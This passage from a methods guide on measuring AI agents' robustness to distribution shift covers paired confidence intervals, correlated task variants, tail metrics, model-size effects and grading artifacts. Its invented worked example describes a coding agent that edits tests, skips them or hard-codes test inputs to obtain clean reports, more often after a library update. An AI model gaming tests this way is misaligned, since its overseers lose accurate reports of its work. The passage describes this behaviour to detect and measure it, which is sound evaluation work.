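The tester should run each task in both its ordinary and its shifted form, and compute the loss task by task. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 ordinary tasks and 70 of the shifted versions, having lost 14 tasks and gained 4. If the tester treats the two sets as unrelated, the 95% interval for the 10-point loss runs from −2 to 22 points. With pairing it runs from 2 to 18, because tasks that are easy or hard in both forms no longer add noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works this out for two models that answer the same questions, and the algebra is the same for one model in two conditions:

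$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{loss}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_0) + \mathrm{Var}(s_1) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_0, s_1)}{n}$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_1$ are a task's scores in its two forms and $n$ is the number of tasks. To claim that one model is more robust than another, the tester needs an interval for the difference between their losses on the same tasks.

Several variants of a task do not count as several tasks, because an agent that fails one will probably fail the others. If each task has $m$ results and any two of them have a correlation of $r$, then $N$ results carry as much information as

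$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent ones. For 100 tasks with five variants each and a correlation of 0.6, this is $500/3.4$, or about 147. At a success rate of 70%, the margin of error is 7.4 points, but a tester who treated the 500 results as independent would report 4.0. Extra variants barely help. Ten per task would raise the 147 to 156, and no number of variants could raise it above 167. Doubling the number of tasks would raise it to 294.

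A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times on each question and found correlations between runs on the same question of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA. On another benchmark, GPT-5 with web search was right in 77% of 3,200 runs, but these covered only 50 questions, so the interval was 69% to 86%. Treating the runs as independent would have given 76% to 79%. All these runs repeated each question with identical wording, and results on reworded questions may agree somewhat less.

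Miller measured the effect on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each given in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times the naive one.

Resampling whole tasks gives a suitable interval for almost any measure of loss. The tester draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps every run of each drawn task in both conditions. They recompute the loss, repeat this several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) automates the procedure. If many tasks come from the same few repositories, the tester should draw repositories instead. If a judge model graded the outputs, the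 tester should also resample the human-labelled examples used to correct its grades.

### Averages, worst cases and tails

An average over several kinds of change can hide a very poor result on one of them. Reporting the worst result avoids this, but it is too pessimistic when the results are noisy. If the true success rate were 70% under each of five changes and each estimate had a standard error of 5 points, the lowest estimate would average about 64%. The tester can avoid this bias by using one set of runs to find the worst change and a new set to measure it.

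Tail reporting covers the worst few percent of cases. *SHARP* (2026), which assesses social harm in models' answers, uses the average over the worst 5% of prompts, called the conditional value at risk. A percentile marks only where that tail begins. Suppose two agents each make 200 runs, so the worst 5% is ten runs. The first agent loses €100 in each of its ten worst runs, and the second loses €100 in nine and €10,000 in one. The tail begins at €100 for both, but its average is €100 for the first agent and €1,090 for the second.

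The choice between a tail average and a percentile also matters in practice. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) had language models write programs that allocate work to servers, and compared each program with a baseline on the same inputs. Some programs were chosen by their average over the worst 5% of these paired differences, and others by the 95th percentile. In the worst 5% of cases, the programs chosen by the average improved on the baseline by 46% to 62% more than those chosen by the percentile.

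A tail average, such as the mean over the worst 5% of runs, needs a graded measure of harm. If runs are scored only as pass or fail, all agents that fail more than 5% of them get the same tail average. The tail is also a small sample, since 5% of 100 tasks is only five. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tried to estimate how heavy the tail was in a standard toxicity test and caught three kinds of false positive that a less careful analyst would have published. With a few hundred runs, describing the worst cases one by one is more informative than extrapolating from them.

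### Why larger models can look more brittle

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, replaced words with synonyms in three benchmarks and tested 23 models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, larger models tended to lose more accuracy than smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. On a reading test and a set of clinical questions, larger models tended to lose less than smaller ones, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67. The researchers conclude that the effect of size depends on the task.

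It also depends on the measure. The table recalculates the MMLU loss for four Llama models. The fifth column first subtracts the 25% that a model would get by guessing.

| Size | Original accuracy | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost | Share of accuracy above guessing lost | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.7% | 0.9 | 3.5% | – | 0.05 |
| 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 12.1% | 21.2% | 0.28 |
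| 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 12.9% | 21.4% | 0.34 |
| 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 11.6% | 16.8% | 0.51 |

The smallest model scored close to chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. Of the other three, the 70B model is the most brittle by difference and log-odds but the least brittle by either share. The ranking of GPT-4.1 mini and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano also depends on the measure, since mini lost more points (8.3 against 7.8) but a smaller share of its accuracy.

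Some of the loss may come from questions that were damaged by rewording. In one published example, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which is not a name for Maslow's theory. This change could lower accuracy more for models that had reliably chosen the proper name than for models that had answered at random.

All-or-nothing scoring can by itself create a trend in measured robustness. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, and a shift lowers it by half a standard deviation for every model. The pass rate falls from 2.3% to 0.6% for a model whose average is two standard deviations below the pass mark, from 50% to 31% for one at the mark, and from 98% to 93% for one two standard deviations above it. The drop in percentage points grows and then shrinks as models improve. They therefore look more brittle at first and then more robust,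 although the shift affects them all equally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same mechanism behind apparent sudden jumps in ability as models grow. This mechanism doesn't explain every jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), addition models that differed only in their random seed still fell into separate clusters under a continuous measure.

In the reading test of Kostić and colleagues, the 70B Llama model lost 5.1 points and the 1B model lost 4.2 when only exact answers counted. With partial credit for shared words, the 70B model lost 3.5 points and the 1B model lost 4.1. The scoring rule therefore changed which model lost more, though the gaps between the models are small enough to be chance.

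The ratio is also biased, in favour of strong models. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on text split into tokens in unusual ways. On a question-answering test, the relative loss fell from 14.65% for Qwen3-4B to 10.84% for Qwen3-14B, which the paper counts as a modest gain in robustness. But the original score rose from 47.56 to 65.33, so both models lost about 7 points. The paper's mathematics results are better evidence because the original scores were 44 to 45 for every size, and all three measures rank models in the same order when they start from the same score. The relative loss in mathematics still fell from 21.09% to 16.21%.

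The relationship between model size and loss can also differ across model families under a single measure. When *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, the relative loss grew with size among Gemma 3 models but shrank with size among GPT-OSS models.

Errors compound over longer outputs, so a larger model that writes longer programs can look more brittle under a shift even if each line is just as reliable as a smaller model's. The tester should therefore report output lengths with and without the shift, and how many runs reached a length or time limit.

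The grader can have a larger effect than any of these. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave models the same questions in 12 prompt formats. On a science exam, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across formats when it was scored by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, but half a point when a judge model graded its full answers. If larger models phrase their answers more freely, a rigid grader could make them look brittle for that reason alone.

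Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the grading. Their human check only partly supports this. For 14% of 50 sampled exam questions, Gemma 2's answer was right in some formats and wrong in others. The average hardly moved because the gains and losses cancelled out.

### A complete evaluation

Suppose a company wants to know how well its coding agent will handle a new version of a software library released after the agent's model. It selects 100 maintenance tasks and prepares each for the old and the new version. The agent attempts every task five times with each version, making 1,000 runs. The company uses hidden tests to check whether the program works. A run is off-goal if the agent gets a clean test report by editing tests, skipping them or writing code that recognises their inputs, all of which the request forbids. All other unsuccessful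 runs count as capability failures.

The figures are invented. The 95% intervals, in brackets, are calculated from one average per task, and the intervals for the change are calculated from the paired differences.

| | Old version | New version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 86% (80 to 92) | 72% (65 to 79) | −14 (−20 to −8) |
| Tasks solved on all five runs | 76% (68 to 84) | 50% (40 to 60) | −26 (−35 to −17) |
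| Off-goal runs | 2% (1 to 3) | 9% (4 to 14) | +7 (+2 to +12) |
| Capability failures | 12% (7 to 17) | 19% (13 to 25) | +7 (+4 to +10) |

The agent kept 84% of its success rate, and its log-odds fell by 0.87. The company reports the difference in success rates as its main measure because an engineer has to redo every failed task. Reviewers also read 50 accepted programs from each condition and found two wrong in each set. Correcting for these errors would lower the success rates to about 83% and 69% and the loss to 13 points, though a sample this small could miss a difference of several points between the two error rates.

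All 45 off-goal runs with the new version came from 12 tasks. To find out whether the agent could do these tasks honestly, the company ran each one five more times with the tests locked against editing and five more times in the original setup. The agent succeeded in 42 of the 60 locked runs and 13 of the 60 runs in the original setup.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated set of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. A conclusion that meets this standard could read:

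> On 100 maintenance tasks from our own repositories, this version of the agent succeeded in 86% of runs with the old library and 72% with the new one, a loss of 14 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 20). It solved 76% of tasks on all five attempts with the old library and 50% with the new one. The share of runs in which it tampered with or evaded the tests rose from 2% to 9%. These runs came from 12 tasks, and the agent succeeded on those tasks much more often when it could not edit the tests, so only part of the loss is due to inability. We will repeat the evaluation if the model, its tools or the library changes.

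The company can justify calling the agent "robust" or "not robust" only if it decided beforehand how large a loss it would accept. If its limit was 5 points, the agent fails, because the whole interval for the loss lies above 5. If the limit was 15, the result is inconclusive, and the company needs more tasks rather than more runs of the same ones.
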